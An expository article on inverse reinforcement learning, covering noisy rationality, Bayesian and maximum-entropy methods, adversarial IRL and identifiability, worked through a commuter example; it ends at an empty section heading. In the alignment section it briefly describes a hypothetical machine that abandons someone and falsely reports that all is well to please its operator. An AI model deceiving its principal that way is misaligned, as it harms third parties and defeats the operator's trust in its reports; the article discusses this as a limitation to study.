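# Inferring human preferences from behaviour: inverse reinforcement learning and active learning

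## What it means to infer preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer supplies a numerical reward, and a program finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most of it. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Economists and control engineers worked on versions of the problem for decades before it had this name, and since about 2015 some AI safety researchers have seen it as a possible way to give machines human values. Active learning, a companion method, lets the learner choose which questions to ask or which situations to watch, instead of waiting to see what the person does next.

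Suppose a commuter can drive to work by a fast road or a scenic one, and over twenty working days she takes the fast road sixteen times and the scenic road four times. Her choices fit at least three explanations of what she wants. She may want to arrive early, and have missed her turning on four sleepy mornings. She may enjoy the scenery and take the scenic road whenever she has time to spare, which an observer has no way of seeing. Or she may have resolved to take the scenic road every day because it calms her, but take the fast road on most mornings because she is in a hurry. A navigation app would send her down the fast road every day if it assumed the first explanation, and down the scenic road every day if it assumed the last.

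### The commuter as a decision process

Researchers usually describe choices like hers with a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice. It has five parts:

- A state, s, is the situation at the moment of choice: the hour, the weather, whether there is a meeting at nine.
- An action, a, is one of the options open in that state. Here there are two, the fast road and the scenic road.
- Transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a), give the chance of each next state s′ after an action. The scenic road at eight o'clock might lead to "at work on time" with probability 0.7 and to "at work, late" with probability 0.3. Only the present state and action matter to these chances, which is what "Markov" means.
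- A reward function, R(s, a), gives each state and action a number for how much the person wants it.
- A discount factor, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. With γ = 0.9, a pleasure one step ahead counts for 90 per cent of the same pleasure now, and a pleasure two steps ahead for 81 per cent.

The total worth of an action combines its immediate reward with the prospects it opens:

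Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′), weighted by T(s′ | s, a))

V(s′) is the value of being in the next state and choosing from there onwards. The distinction between R and Q matters a lot for inference. A commuter who avoids the scenic road may love the view but dread her manager, so anyone who assumes her choices reflect only her opinion of the view will misjudge her preferences.

Her policy, π(a | s), is the probability that she takes each action in each state, and the twenty days are a small sample of the behaviour it describes. Her planner, p, is whatever turns her reward function, R, into that policy: π = p(R). It includes her reasoning ability, habits, biases and false beliefs about traffic. An observer who sees some of π cannot infer R without assuming something about p. That assumption is the behavioural model, which *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse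 reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) describes as an account of how an agent's preferences relate to its behaviour. Misspecification is a mismatch between this model and how the person actually chooses.

### Noisy rationality

The simplest behavioural model is perfect optimality, in which the person always takes the action with the highest Q. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a perfect optimiser will almost always have one best action in each state, so the model cannot account for people who do different things in what looks like the same situation.

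The usual repair is noisy rationality, which also goes by the names Boltzmann rationality and softmax choice. A noisily rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in that state and makes the probabilities add up to one. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose the fast road is worth one unit more than the scenic road. At β = 0 the commuter is equally likely to take either road. At β = 1 she takes the fast road 73 per cent of the time, at β = 1.39 she takes it 80 per cent of the time, as in the record above, and at β = 5 she takes it more than 99 per cent of the time.

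Her record fixes only the product of β and the gap in value between the roads. A split of sixteen days to four fits a gap of one unit with β at about 1.4 as well as it fits a gap of ten units with β at about 0.14. We therefore can't tell from the record whether she cares slightly and chooses carefully or cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods treat β as a single fixed number for the noisiness of all human feedback. The paper proposes adjusting β so that answers which probably reflect a bias carry less weight.

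The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the formula in 1959 as a model of human choice. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) proves that if this assumption holds both for choices and for the value of having them, and some standard conditions are met, such as better actions getting higher probability, then the formula is the only one possible. He also points out that the assumption fails when options resemble one another. If the county opened a second scenic road almost identical to the first, the fast road would have to keep its odds of four to one against each of them, so its predicted share would fall from 80 per cent to 67. A real commuter would more likely take the fast road as often as before and split her other days between the two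 scenic roads.

The noise itself can be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust recount that economists derive the same exponential formula by assuming that the person makes no mistakes. They suppose that each option carries an extra reward that she can see and the observer cannot, such as a good mood or a podcast to finish. The formula results if these hidden rewards follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell curve. Some work in machine learning instead treats the randomness as error. The commuter's four days on the scenic road were therefore all right choices under the economists' interpretation, but mistakes under the other. The formula fits her record equally well in both cases, so the fit can't show which interpretation is correct.

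### Why infer a reward when one could copy the behaviour?

A machine could instead imitate the commuter and take the fast road four times in five. Imitation has the advantage of not requiring anyone to assume that the commuter is at all rational. The main argument for inferring a reward is that it remains useful when circumstances change. If roadworks close half of the fast road, the old policy is useless, but a reward function that weighs time against scenery can still be used to rank the new options. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Saurabh Arora and Prashant Doshi similarly argue in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a reward remains useful even to a learner whose situation differs mildly from that of the person it observed.

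Rawat and Rust give two examples. In the first, researchers trained programs to control a simulated four-legged "ant" and then disabled two of its legs. A program trained by imitation failed completely, while one with a separately learned reward developed a new crawling gait. The second example is from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone gives no indication of what a lower one would do. A team including Rust inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed how the same people would buy and sell cars under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. These results come from a simulation and are only as good as the inferred preferences. Rawat and Rust warn that if a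 learned reward includes features of the environment where the behaviour was observed, it will work no better in a new environment than a copied policy. A self-driving car with such a reward could do well in the city where its data was collected and fail on country roads.

Inference can also allow a machine to do better than the demonstrator. If the four scenic drives were lapses, an imitator repeats them, whereas a machine that maximises the inferred reward takes the fast road every time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2007 result showing that a learner can sometimes find a policy that outperforms the human's. This benefit depends on having the right planner, because if the commuter chose the scenic drives for good reasons, always taking the fast road deprives her of something she wanted.

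Sometimes the goal is to learn the reward itself. Ramachandran and Amir, who in 2007 recast IRL as assigning probabilities to possible reward functions, gave the example of preference elicitation, which aims to find out what a person wants, whether or not any machine will act on it.

### Where the idea came from

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed revealed preference theory in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first, and a consistent shopper will not later choose the second when she can afford both. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did not rely on unobservable quantities of satisfaction. But his theory left no room for mistakes, since whatever the shopper picks counts as what she prefers.

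In control engineering, Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 when a given linear control system is optimal, that is, when there is some cost function that the controller could be minimising. His question began the field of inverse optimal control, which later researchers applied to human arm movements. In economics, John Rust published the founding work on sequences of choices in 1987, extending Daniel McFadden's earlier model of one-off decisions. Rust worked in structural econometrics, where researchers try to recover the preferences and beliefs behind choices rather than only summarise the choices.

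Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem for machine learning in a 1998 paper, "Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments". Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour and gave three procedures for doing so. They intended the method for teaching machines skills by example and for discovering what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is pursuing. Work in econometrics and machine learning then developed largely separately, but Rawat and Rust show that the two fields ended up with nearly the same mathematics, including the exponential choice formula.

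### The move into AI alignment

For its first fifteen years, IRL was mainly a tool for robotics and for modelling behaviour. Around 2015 it acquired the more ambitious purpose of helping very capable machines learn what their operators intend. In *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares (2015) argued that nobody could safely write down what such a machine should pursue. One of his examples is an early proposal to build machines that produce signs of human happiness, such as smiles and cheerful voices. The easiest way to achieve that goal is to manufacture vast numbers of small smiling puppets. Soares therefore looked for systems that could learn their operators' intentions, and IRL was one of his candidates.

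He did not think it was enough as it stood. Suppose a person's friend must go into hiding, and a machine can either take him to safety or abandon him somewhere dangerous, spend the money saved on the person's comfort, and report that all is well. If she trusts the report, she may be happier with what she sees when the machine abandons him, though she would be appalled if she knew the facts. People's preferences are about what actually happens, and a method based only on what they observe and how they respond can miss this.

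*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says cautiously that IRL "may offer a viable approach" to systems that acquire values while running. Almost the same sentence appears in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), which *AI Magazine* first published in 2015 and which was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. This version specifies that the system observes a "rational or nearly rational actor", and "nearly" is an important qualification.

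Researchers have since applied the approach to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train them, fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of answers, assuming noisy rationality. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) returns to demonstrations, with a method that learns an explicit reward from expert-written responses by finding features that separate them from the model's own attempts.

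### Three questions

Someone who asks whether IRL "works" can easily get an answer to a different question from the one they intended. The example of the commuter's twenty days raises three questions.

Even an observer who knows the driver's planner exactly will find many reward functions that fit her behaviour. For example, adding ten to the reward of every road on every day would not change how she drives. Ng and Russell called this multiplicity "degeneracy" and treated it as a central difficulty from the start. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Mathematical proofs can establish how close a given kind of data comes to this.

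Inferring preferences from behaviour depends on which planner produced the behaviour. Rawat and Rust observe that programs now beat every human at chess, so people evidently are not perfect optimisers, but they find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people whose reasoning is limited. The planner may also change while the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a film viewer who samples many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers most. Her early choices reflect her curiosity more than her taste, and a learner that treats them as settled preferences will recommend the wrong films.

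A person's preferences can conflict, so inferring them requires deciding which ones to target. On Sunday evening the commuter wants a calm drive on Monday, but at ten to eight on Monday she wants to be at her desk. Her momentary preference is the pull she feels at the wheel. Her considered preference is what she would want, or endorse wanting, after informed reflection. Treating the Monday rush as a lapse, or the Sunday resolution as idle talk, requires a normative assumption, which is a judgement about what counts as her preference and what counts as her mistake. No amount of observed driving can supply that judgement. Soares thought that a machine built to do as its operators intend might still fall short here, because operators often do not know what they would want with more knowledge and more time to think. The Future of Life Institute's survey listed a related question for research,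 namely how far people's preferences converge as they learn new facts. If the commuter's resolutions shift with whatever she last read about stress, she may have no single considered preference to infer.

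## How inverse reinforcement learning turns choices into a reward function

An IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing among the many reward functions that fit the same behaviour. Without one, it can return a reward of zero for everything, which makes every road equally good and so fits any record of driving. The main algorithms differ mostly in this rule and in how they account for a person whose choices vary from day to day.

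Most of them first shrink the search. They describe each action by a short list of features, φ(s, a), such as whether it gets the commuter to work early or takes her past a lake, and they suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a)

The learner then only has to find the weights, θ. A programmer usually writes the list of features. If the commuter cares about something that is not on it, such as avoiding a junction where she once crashed, no choice of weights can represent that.

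### Maximum margin and feature matching

In 2000 Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the demonstrator outperforms the alternatives by the most. As Rawat and Rust describe the rule, the demonstrator's total reward must exceed that of every alternative policy by a margin. A reward of zero everywhere fails because it leaves no margin. In 2006 Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined the rule by requiring a larger margin over policies that differ more from the demonstrator's behaviour.

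This approach fails for the commuter because no weight makes her mix of roads better than every alternative. If the scenic road has a reward of 0 and the fast road has a reward of θ, her sixteen fast days in twenty give her an average reward of 0.8θ a day. She would do better by always taking the fast road if θ is positive, or always taking the scenic road if θ is negative. Brian Ziebart and colleagues argued more generally in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that features always miss some of what the demonstrator cared about.

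In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng aimed only to match a person's total reward, without identifying her reward function. If reward is a weighted sum of features, then a policy's total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature counts, meaning the average discounted total of each feature it collects. A machine whose feature counts equal the commuter's therefore gets the same total reward as she does under any set of weights, including her true ones. This helps someone building a robot chauffeur, but not someone who wants to know what the commuter values, because many different weights lead to the same counts.

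### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 method keeps all the candidate reward functions and gives each one a probability. The learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function, set before it observes any behaviour. It then uses noisy rationality to compute how likely the observed choices would be under each candidate, and combines these likelihoods with the prior using Bayes' rule to get a posterior.

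Suppose the learner considers only two hypotheses. Under the first, the fast road is worth one unit more to the commuter than the scenic road, and under the second it is worth one unit less. The learner sets the rationality coefficient β to 1, starts with even odds, and observes the commuter on four mornings. She takes the fast road on three of them.

Under the first hypothesis she takes the fast road with probability 0.73 and the scenic road with probability 0.27, and under the second these numbers swap. Each fast morning therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by the ratio of these probabilities, which is e, or about 2.72, and each scenic morning divides the odds by the same amount. Three fast mornings and one scenic one leave the odds at e², about 7.4 to 1, so the learner gives the first hypothesis a probability of about 88 per cent.

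That figure depends heavily on what the learner assumed. With β at 0.5 the same four mornings would give 73 per cent, and with β at 5 they would give odds of 22,000 to 1. If the learner also considered a third hypothesis, that she is indifferent between the roads, and started with all three equally likely, the third would get 34 per cent and the first would get 58. More data doesn't correct a wrong assumption. After the full twenty days the odds between the original two hypotheses pass 160,000 to 1. If the commuter prefers the scenic road but takes the fast one because she is always in a hurry, the learner will be almost certain of the wrong hypothesis.

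Real problems have far more than two candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a procedure that moves among reward functions and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. Scoring a candidate means working out how a person with that reward would plan, which is slow. Gleave and Toyer observed in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that researchers had so far demonstrated the Bayesian method only in fairly simple environments.

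Ramachandran and Amir used the Bayesian view to show that Ng and Russell's maximum margin algorithm picks the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior. That prior peaks sharply at zero, so anyone who uses the algorithm is in effect assuming that most states have no reward.

### Maximum causal entropy, step by step

Ziebart and colleagues went back to feature matching in 2008 and 2010 and added a tie-breaker. Among all the policies whose feature counts match the demonstrator's, they choose the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is:

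H = −Σ π(a | s) · log π(a | s)

Entropy, a measure of unpredictability, is zero when the person always does the same thing and 0.69 when she is equally likely to do either of two things. Choosing the most unpredictable policy that fits the data, an idea that goes back to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, adds the least structure beyond what the data support. Causal entropy sums the unpredictability of each choice given only what the person knows when she makes it.

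Maximising entropy while holding the feature counts fixed is a standard constrained optimisation problem. Its solution attaches a multiplier to each constraint, and Gleave and Toyer show that these multipliers behave as the reward weights θ. The policy that comes out is noisily rational with β equal to 1, and it satisfies three equations:

Q(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a) + γ × (the average of V(s′), weighted by T(s′ | s, a))

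V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The first two make up the soft Bellman equation. The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner, sets V(s) to the largest of the Q values. The soft version replaces this maximum with the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, which is always somewhat higher. A state with two options worth 1 each has an ordinary value of 1 and a soft value of 1.69.

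In a worked example of the algorithm, the scenic road forks after a mile into a lake branch and a village branch. Over twenty days, the commuter takes the fast road sixteen times, the lake branch three times and the village branch once. The feature "early" counts 1 for the fast road, and the feature "lake" counts 1 for the lake branch. Her observed counts average 0.80 a day for "early" and 0.15 for "lake". Both weights start at zero, and there is no discounting.

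The backward pass starts from the last choice and works towards the first. At the fork both branches have a Q of 0, so the fork has a soft value of log 2, or 0.69. At home, the fast road therefore has a Q of 0 and the scenic road a Q of 0.69. The third equation turns these Q values into a policy that takes the fast road one time in three.

The forward pass follows that policy from home and computes how often each feature should occur. The expected count for "early" is 0.33. The expected count for "lake" is two thirds times one half, which is also 0.33.

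The gradient is the observed count minus the expected count, and it gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. For "early" it is 0.80 − 0.33 = +0.47 and for "lake" it is 0.15 − 0.33 = −0.18. The algorithm adds a fraction of these numbers to the weights and repeats from the backward pass. The lake weight falls at first, even though she chose the lake over the village three times out of four, because the initial guess greatly overestimates how often she takes the scenic road. Later rounds correct this as the weight on "early" rises. The weights settle at about 2.77 for "early" and 1.10 for "lake", where the expected and observed counts agree.

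The starting policy also differs from the Bayesian method's. With both weights at zero, the soft equation gives each of the three complete routes a probability of one third. Ramachandran and Amir put ordinary Q values into the exponential formula, so their learner would give the fast road a probability of one half and each branch of the scenic road one quarter. Rawat and Rust count this as a flaw, because it favours routes with fewer forks even when the total rewards are equal. The soft equation instead makes the scenic road more attractive because it forks, even if the two branches are nearly identical. Pitis pointed out this problem with similar options in the exponential formula itself.

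When the reward is a weighted sum, this loop also performs maximum likelihood estimation, which means it moves towards the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Gleave and Toyer prove this for cases with enough data to reflect the true transition probabilities. Maximum likelihood estimation does not require a weighted sum, so a neural network can supply the reward instead. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses the gap between observed and expected visits as an error signal to adjust the network's connections. The original feature-matching argument no longer applies to such rewards, though Gleave and Toyer say the method still seems to work well in practice.

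### Why the entropy has to be causal

Ziebart's 2008 version maximised the entropy of whole journeys instead of individual choices. The two versions agree when each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, the 2008 version does not separate the commuter's choices from her luck, and Gleave and Toyer show that extending its formula to such settings produces a model of someone who seeks risk.

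Suppose a traveller's short cut crosses a ford that is passable one day in ten, and getting across is worth five units more to her than having to turn back. The older formula weights each journey by its probability times the exponential of its reward. The weights are 0.1 × e⁵, or about 15, for a successful crossing and 0.9 for a failure, so the model predicts that 94 per cent of her attempts will succeed. The formula wrongly makes an outcome more likely the more she values it, so a learner using it would infer the wrong preferences from any risky choice. Maximising causal entropy avoids this problem because that quantity excludes the randomness of the world.

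Both versions take a lot of computation. The time needed to list every possible journey grows exponentially with journey length, and *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact forward-backward procedure that avoids this by building up the counts one step at a time. But the classic algorithm still needs to know all the states and the transition probabilities. Guided cost learning, published by Chelsea Finn and colleagues in 2016, relaxed these requirements enough to handle robot control. It uses a neural network for the reward, estimates the expected counts from sampled behaviour, and improves the policy only a little between reward updates instead of solving the whole planning problem each time.

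### The same equations in economics

Economists derived the soft Bellman equation two decades before Ziebart, without mentioning entropy. Their dynamic discrete choice models extend the hidden-reward account of noisy choice, including its Gumbel distribution, to sequences of decisions.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that the two models are equivalent. In the economists' model, each option's value is Q plus an independent Gumbel term with an average of zero. The value of the best option is then log Σ exp(Q) on average, and the probability that a given option is best follows the exponential formula. In the machine learning model, a person chooses probabilities that maximise her average Q plus the entropy of her choice. These probabilities also follow the exponential formula, and the maximum is again log Σ exp(Q). Substituting either result into the planning problem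 gives the same soft Bellman equation. That equation has exactly one solution, so a given reward function produces the same behaviour in both models, and we cannot tell from a record of states and actions, however long, which model produced it.

The commuter's original choice between two roads shows how the meaning of noise differs between the two models. With β at 1, her 80 per cent preference for the fast road corresponds to a gap in value of 1.39, and the entropy of her choice is 0.50. In the economists' model, the hidden reward of the road she takes averages 0.22 on fast days and 1.61 on scenic days, because she takes the scenic road only when hidden rewards outweigh the gap of 1.39. The average over all her days is also 0.50. This amount is the pleasure she gets from things the observer can't see in the economists' model, and a bonus for being unpredictable in the other.

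What a machine should do for her depends on why she sometimes took the scenic road. A car that always took the fast road would leave her 0.22 units a day worse off if she had hidden reasons for those choices, but 0.28 units a day better off if they were plain mistakes, as in Ramachandran and Amir's model.

Rawat and Rust, who lean towards the economists' view, doubt that people care about the entropy of their own behaviour. They mention a third interpretation, from Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), in which entropy stands for the effort of gathering information. A commuter who doesn't check the traffic every morning will sometimes choose the worse road, but not checking may still be sensible. Rawat and Rust note that this interpretation covers one-off choices, and that extending it to sequences of choices would require a model of how a person's beliefs change as they learn.

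The two fields also arrived at similar computations. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm starts with trial values for the reward parameters, solves the soft Bellman equation, measures how well the predicted choices fit the data, and repeats with new values, and Ziebart's algorithm follows essentially the same steps.

### Adversarial methods

Solving a planning problem at every step is impractical for a robot with many joints, which has too many possible states to list. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), or GAIL, avoids this explicit calculation by training two programs against each other. A classifier estimates whether each pair of state and action came from the demonstrator or the learner. The learner uses reinforcement learning to produce behaviour that the classifier attributes to the demonstrator. This pushes the learner's occupancy measure,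 which records how often it takes each action in each state, towards the demonstrator's.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) describes GAIL as equivalent to solving an IRL problem, with a penalty on complicated cost functions, and then running ordinary reinforcement learning on the resulting cost function. GAIL doesn't produce a usable reward, because when the learner succeeds, the classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the expert's and gives every state and action a score of one half. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore do not count GAIL as an IRL algorithm.

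Their own method, AIRL, gives the classifier a particular form so that a reward can be read out of it:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here D is the estimated probability that the demonstrator produced the behaviour, π is the learner's current policy, and f is a function that the classifier learns. At the end of a successful contest D is one half, which means that f equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. This is a valid reward function in the original environment, but it only says "do what the demonstrator did". Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

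f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The h terms take the form of potential shaping, a change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in the environment where it was observed. They are meant to capture what the classifier has learned about the environment, so that g can represent what the demonstrator wants. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state, the true reward and g both depend only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

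They tested the restriction in small, randomly generated environments with sixteen states and four actions. AIRL recovered the true reward when g could depend only on the state. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped version of the reward, and a program using that version in a new environment did only slightly better than one acting at random.

The test with the disabled ant comes from the same paper. The researchers used the true reward to train a policy that made a healthy ant run forwards, and AIRL learned its own reward from that policy's behaviour. They then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The ant turned to face the way it was going and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs. The policy that GAIL had copied from the healthy ant scored −59, and an earlier adversarial method that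 also learned a reward scored about −44.

A policy trained on the true reward scored 316, so the inferred reward was good enough to get the ant moving but achieved less than half the possible score. This was also an easy case for inference, because the demonstrator was a well-trained program with one simple goal, and that goal suited restricting the reward to states. The same restriction cut AIRL's score from 1,840 to 892 on a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah, where nothing changed between training and testing. *f-IRL* (2020) repeated the ant test with a different algorithm and also obtained a crawling gait, but could not reproduce AIRL's published performance.

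The requirement that reward depend only on the state is awkward for human preferences. Rawat and Rust point out that it rarely holds in economics, where people care about what they do and pay as well as where they end up. Once reward can depend on the action, a change in g can cancel a change in h, and the classifier cannot separate how much someone enjoys a drive from what they expect to gain after it.

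### Classification, regression and faster learning

Some recent work on IRL replaces the contest with a sequence of routine statistical tasks. The idea comes from the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller, who in 1993 avoided repeatedly solving the planning problem by first estimating people's choice probabilities directly from the data.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) begins with the observation that the logarithm of each choice probability can serve as the reward. For the commuter, this gives −0.22 for the fast road and −1.61 for the scenic road. These rewards reproduce her behaviour perfectly, and they satisfy the soft Bellman equation with every future value equal to zero. The same method works for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit to her behaviour is no evidence that the learner has found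 what she wants.

The paper's method, GenPQR, starts from this trivial answer. A classifier estimates the probability of each action in each state. The user then supplies a normalisation, an outside fact about the reward, such as that staying at home is worth zero in every state or that the average reward in each state has a known value. Given that fact, the true reward under the model is the solution to a linear equation, which ordinary regression methods can find. In the paper's experiments, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires one well-observed action with a known reward. GenPQR also stayed accurate as the number of actions grew.

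The paper also proves that the normalisation is often unnecessary. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed, the logarithms of the choice probabilities rank any two policies exactly as the normalised reward would. The outside fact matters for predicting behaviour in a changed environment or interpreting the reward itself. For instance, if roadworks alter the commuter's options, a wrong assumption about the value of staying at home can lead to wrong predictions.

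A related 2025 method, GLADIUS, trains one neural network to estimate Q and another to estimate the average value of the next state, then subtracts to get the reward. It needs a normalising action but no model of the transitions. According to Rawat and Rust, it is the first method that minimises errors in the Bellman equation to come with a proof that it will converge on the best answer instead of getting stuck at a poor one. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the true functions.

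Other researchers have asked how many demonstrations a learner needs. Earlier guarantees for IRL had the error falling in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting it to a tenth would take a hundred times as much data. This was odd because straightforward imitation, which makes no use of the environment, already had a guarantee of 1/n. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a 1/n rate for IRL when rewards are weighted sums of features. The rate applies to both the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour and the squared error in the weights, so ten times the data is enough to cut the bound on either to a tenth. For the weights, they also show that no method can do substantially better when each action has only one possible outcome and the model is correct.

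With unlimited data, matching features under an entropy bonus gives the same answer as maximising likelihood. With a finite sample from a world where outcomes are uncertain, the answers can differ because the two methods handle chance outcomes in the sample differently. The feature-matching problem is still convex, meaning that an algorithm going steadily downhill cannot get trapped in a poor solution, but the likelihood problem in general is not.

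The faster rate holds even if the person is not noisily rational, but the learner then converges on the weights in its model that best imitate her, which may differ from her actual weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in the weights by how much it affects predicted behaviour. A learner can therefore reach zero error by this measure while still being wrong about any part of the commuter's reward that her driving does not reveal.

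## Proofs about what rational behaviour reveals

Even if we watched a commuter long enough to know her policy exactly, and she really were noisily rational, we could not work out her reward function. Several theorems establish how much would be missing. Most importantly, her choices in one environment do not show whether she wants something for its own sake or for what it leads to.

### From choices to values

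The exponential formula for noisy rationality also works backwards. If we divide the probability of one action by the probability of another in the same state, the sum at the bottom cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

log π(a | s) − log π(b | s) = β · (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))

Kang calls this step the Hotz–Miller inversion.

A second commuter drives the scenic road on 73 per cent of mornings and the fast road on 27 per cent. The natural logarithm of 73/27 is about 1. As with the first commuter, this fixes only the product of β and the gap in value, so a gap of one unit with β at 1 fits as well as a gap of two with β at 0.5. Watching her in another environment would not help, because doubling every reward while halving β never changes the formula's predictions. This does not matter for a car that chooses routes only for her. But a couple who share a car and want to know which of them cares more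 about the route cannot find out from any record of their driving.

We set β to 1 from here on. The inversion then gives exact differences in value, but only between actions in the same state. We can work out how much more she values one road than the other when she is tired, and do the same for when she is rested, but we can't compare the value of a tired morning with that of a rested one.

A perfect optimiser would reveal even less. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that such a person's choices show which action is best in each state but not by how much. Those choices would fit a reward of any fixed positive size for the chosen action and zero for the rest.

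### Potential shaping

Q is an action's immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, so recovering the reward means subtracting that future value. Cao and colleagues count how much the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy determines only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one per state. For a town with 1,000 junctions and three roads out of each, the reward function has 3,000 entries, and even unlimited driving data leaves 1,000 degrees of freedom.

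The free numbers turn out to be the values of the states. We can pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v(s′), weighted by T(s′ | s, a))

Any two rewards of this form differ by potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Shaping starts from a potential, Φ, which is an arbitrary number for each state, and changes the reward to

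R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step, shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters to her reward and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves. Over a long journey, the amount added for entering each state cancels the amount subtracted for leaving it. Only the subtraction for the starting state remains, and her choices can't change it, so her behaviour stays the same. Kang credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with proving in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in the economists' model of noisy choice.

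If every v(s) is set to zero, the reward is the logarithm of the policy, which is the perfect but uninformative fit from which GenPQR starts. This reward fits because the probabilities in each state add up to one, and the logarithm of one is zero. It describes a person who expects no future value from any state and so chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted person.

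### Scenery or sleep

A small example shows why the ambiguity matters. The second commuter wakes rested after a day on the scenic road and tired after a day on the fast road. She takes the scenic road 73 per cent of the time, whether she is rested or tired. Her discount factor is 0.5, to keep the arithmetic simple.

Perhaps she enjoys the scenery, and her reward is 1 for the scenic road and 0 for the fast road, however she slept. Her sleep doesn't affect later rewards, so the roads differ in value by 1, which gives the 73 per cent probability that she takes the scenic road. In every case, this reward equals the logarithm of her policy plus 1.31.

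Or perhaps she doesn't care about the road but hates being tired. Her reward is then 1 on a rested morning and −1 on a tired one, whichever way she drives. Taking the scenic road makes the next morning worth two units more, which the discount factor halves to one. The gap in value is again 1, so she still takes the scenic road 73 per cent of the time. A potential of 0 for "rested" and 2 for "tired" turns the scenery reward into exactly the sleep reward.

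In June, pollen along the scenic road starts keeping her awake at night, so she wakes tired after taking that road and rested after taking the fast one. She will still take the scenic road 73 per cent of the time if she likes the scenery, but only 27 per cent of the time if she likes her sleep. Even with a century of records from before June, we could not have predicted which. A car that relied on the wrong explanation would take her down the wrong road most days.

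Robert Lucas raised a form of this problem in economics in 1976. He argued that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to the old rules will mispredict the effects of a reform. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mostly infer preferences to predict the effects of such changes, while IRL researchers mostly want to train machines from demonstrations. A machine that operates in the same environment as its demonstrator can often perform adequately even if the inferred reward is wrong.

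### Differences that no behaviour could reveal

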